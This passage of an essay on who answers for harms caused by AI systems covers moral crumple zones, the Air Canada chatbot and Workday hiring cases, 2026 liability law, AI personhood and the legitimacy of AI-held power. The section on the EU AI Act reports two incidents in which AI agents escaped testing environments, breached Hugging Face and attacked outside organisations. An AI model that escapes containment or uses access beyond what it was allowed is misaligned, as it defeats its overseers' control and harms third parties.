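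Nissenbaum thought people should keep accountability separate from compensation, and she also favoured strict liability for software. These recommendations fit together well because a company that has to pay whether or not it was careless has less reason to hide the cause of an accident.

### Operators who take the blame

People looking for someone to hold responsible sometimes stop too soon, at whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator in Elish's cases absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

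In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators believed it had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but the system had given them little practice at such flying and then returned control to them when it was most difficult.

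Responsibility for the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, is less clear. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and could probably have braked in time. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on one person to stay alert through hours when almost nothing happened. Both the driver and the company had some power to prevent the death.

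A firm can create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. If it requires a manager to approve all of its AI purchasing agent's 1,000 daily orders, the manager has about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The manager has nominal authority over every order and will look responsible for any bad one, but the firm has made proper review impossible. Requiring a human to make the final decision can therefore make accountability worse if nobody checks whether the human has time to decide.

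### How each view can serve as an excuse

Heyndels warns that developers can evade responsibility for the bad effects of technology by claiming that it is neutral. A developer who says "it is only a tool" shifts the blame to the user. Under the independent-holder view, a developer can instead make the excuse that the system acted by itself. A company could use both excuses, telling its customers that the choice was theirs and its regulators that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do.

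A company may be right that the user is to blame for the harm, as with a murder committed with a hammer, or that nobody foresaw a particular answer from its chatbot. In either case, the company may still have been able to prevent the harm. Two legal cases show how courts can deal with these excuses.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare later. Airline employees then said that Air Canada didn't allow this. Moffatt brought a small claim against the airline at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

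Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and said that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though the airline may not have meant to make a claim about machine agency. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) reports that the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, according to Mondaq, and awarded Moffatt $812.02.

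Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an agent in its own right. If a human employee had given Moffatt the same advice, the airline would normally have been liable, even though employees choose their own words. To avoid liability, the airline would have needed to show that the chatbot was independent of it, like a travel agent with a separate business. A court can therefore hold a system's owner liable without deciding whether the system can make choices. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault.

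### Mobley v. Workday

Workday makes software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and never got one. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

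In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that employment discrimination laws do not cover software vendors. Those laws also apply to "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they would traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. Whether the vendor used AI or a person to read applications made no difference.

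Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools do take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

She also described a case in which both the vendor and the employers might escape liability. In it, a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, and the employers who use it do not know that it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin said that the law on agents exists to close this kind of gap.

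The ruling combines parts of both views. Lin treated the software as doing more than carrying out an employer's instructions, a point that supporters of the independent-holder view emphasise. But Workday, rather than the software, may be held responsible, as supporters of the instrument view would recommend. The law can recognise that a system takes part in decisions without giving it any duties of its own.

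No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The 2024 ruling let the case continue on claims about unequal effects, which don't require proof of intent. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday must also face claims under California law. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

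Workday now describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" in dispute. It says that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, and that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is close to Dahl's test for power because it looks at results with and without the tools. But people join such a lawsuit because employers rejected or ignored them, so their reports would look similar even if the tools had affected applicants in general.

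The comparison Mobley needs may be difficult to make. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data from the case contains no ages. If Lin also requires each applicant to sue separately, few will find it worth the expense, and a court may never consider any pattern across thousands of applications.

### The law in December 2026

Some American states no longer let defendants use the excuse that an AI system acted by itself. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI didn't cause it or that someone else was partly at fault. Supporters urged the governor to sign the bill in a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), arguing that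 injured people would otherwise have no recourse. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must normally prove that a defect caused their loss, but a court can presume this if the technology makes proof too difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The directive also addresses much of Matthias's worry about machines that change in use, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale, such as one caused by an update or by further learning under its control.

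The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Mobley, Moffatt or the pensioner. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may limit this defence. Victims of an unforeseeable failure, the case that worried Matthias most, may therefore get no compensation.

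The EU's AI Act makes developers answer to a regulator instead of compensating victims. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The EU AI Office's first major test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents left their testing environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information after it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

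*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Investigators could ask whether the companies had properly assessed the risks beforehand, which was in the companies' power even if the agents' later actions were not. They would not have to show that anyone at either company told the agents to attack. But the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. If it does not, legislators could extend the duty to assess risks to internal testing without settling whether the agents acted on their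 own.

### Could the system itself be responsible?

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Critics objected that this would protect manufacturers. Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

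The best case for AI personhood is practical and doesn't depend on machines being conscious or deserving rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that the hardest cases are those in which nobody can identify a human owner to take responsibility for an AI system. Such a system might become important to a fragile network, so that its failure would hurt many people. Shipping law has long dealt with a similar problem. If a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, the injured party can often bring a claim against the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it without finding the ship morally at fault.

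An AI system with its own funds or insurance could work in the same way, but the effect on victims would depend on whom else they could claim from. Suppose an AI trading agent is a legal person with $10,000, and causes a loss of $1 million. If the victims can claim only from the agent, they lose at least $990,000, while the people who made money from it lose nothing more. If they can also claim from its developer and deployer, the agent's personhood gives them an additional source of compensation.

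The Pope's warning is therefore convincing against personhood that replaces human liability, but much less convincing against personhood that adds to it. Even then, personhood is useful only when no solvent person can be found. If the owner is known, a court can order the owner to pay. Legislators could also prevent many ownerless systems by requiring anyone who runs an AI agent on their computers to register a responsible person, though this would not cover systems in countries without such a rule.

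Legal personhood would not make an AI system fully accountable. A company that pays damages has managers who may lose their jobs and shareholders who want to avoid a repetition. An AI system might explain what it did, but somebody would have to check whether the explanation was true. Taking money from the system would change its behaviour only if it had some use for the money, and retraining it looks more like repair than punishment. The case for blaming a future system would be much stronger if it could understand why its act was wrong and change its conduct for that reason, though its makers might still share the blame.

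### Could power held by an AI system be legitimate?

Even a system that does no harm may lack the right to decide. Lazar argues that power over others needs justifying because it can threaten individual freedom, social equality and people's collective ability to govern themselves. His three standards concern what power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. He applies them mainly to people who exercise power through AI, but one can also ask whether a system that held power itself could meet them.

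Suppose a town lets an AI system allocate its council flats. The "what" standard requires the system to pursue justified ends. In principle, this is the easiest standard for a machine to meet, because the system might house needier people than the old committee did, and house them faster. Lazar thinks that much work on making AI safe or aligned considers only this standard, as if good results were enough.

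The "how" standard requires fair procedures, which for Lazar include treating like cases alike, giving people reasons they can understand, letting them contest decisions, and reviewing and possibly dismissing decision-makers who persistently misbehave. A complex model may be unable to give the real reasons for its decisions. Review and dismissal are also in tension with the idea that the system itself holds power, because a town that can do both has some control over the system.

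The tension is manageable, since a bank manager still has power over loan applicants even though head office can overrule the manager. The housing system could have a similar position if a family could appeal to a human panel and stay in its home until the panel decided, because an appeal that took two years would do little for a family that had already lost its home.

The "who" standard requires proper authority. For important institutions, Lazar says, authority should come from the people they serve. The system's developer cannot grant that authority, just as Apple and Google could not grant it for contact tracing. But the town's residents might vote to give the system the job for a year, with a new vote before each renewal. If people can authorise a mayor whom they didn't train and don't fully understand, it is not obvious why they could never authorise a machine.

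A defender of the system could add that it might improve social equality. Lazar objects to power partly because it puts some citizens above others, and a machine is not a citizen. A family that waits on a machine's decision doesn't have to flatter a local official. But this works only if no official or company secretly controls the machine, and that condition also makes it harder to ensure that residents can control it.

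The yearly vote also has to offer a real alternative. If the town has dismissed its housing staff and nobody else can do the work, residents may vote to renew the system every year because otherwise no one would allocate the flats. The system would still have their formal consent, but it would have much weaker authority than a mayor they could replace.
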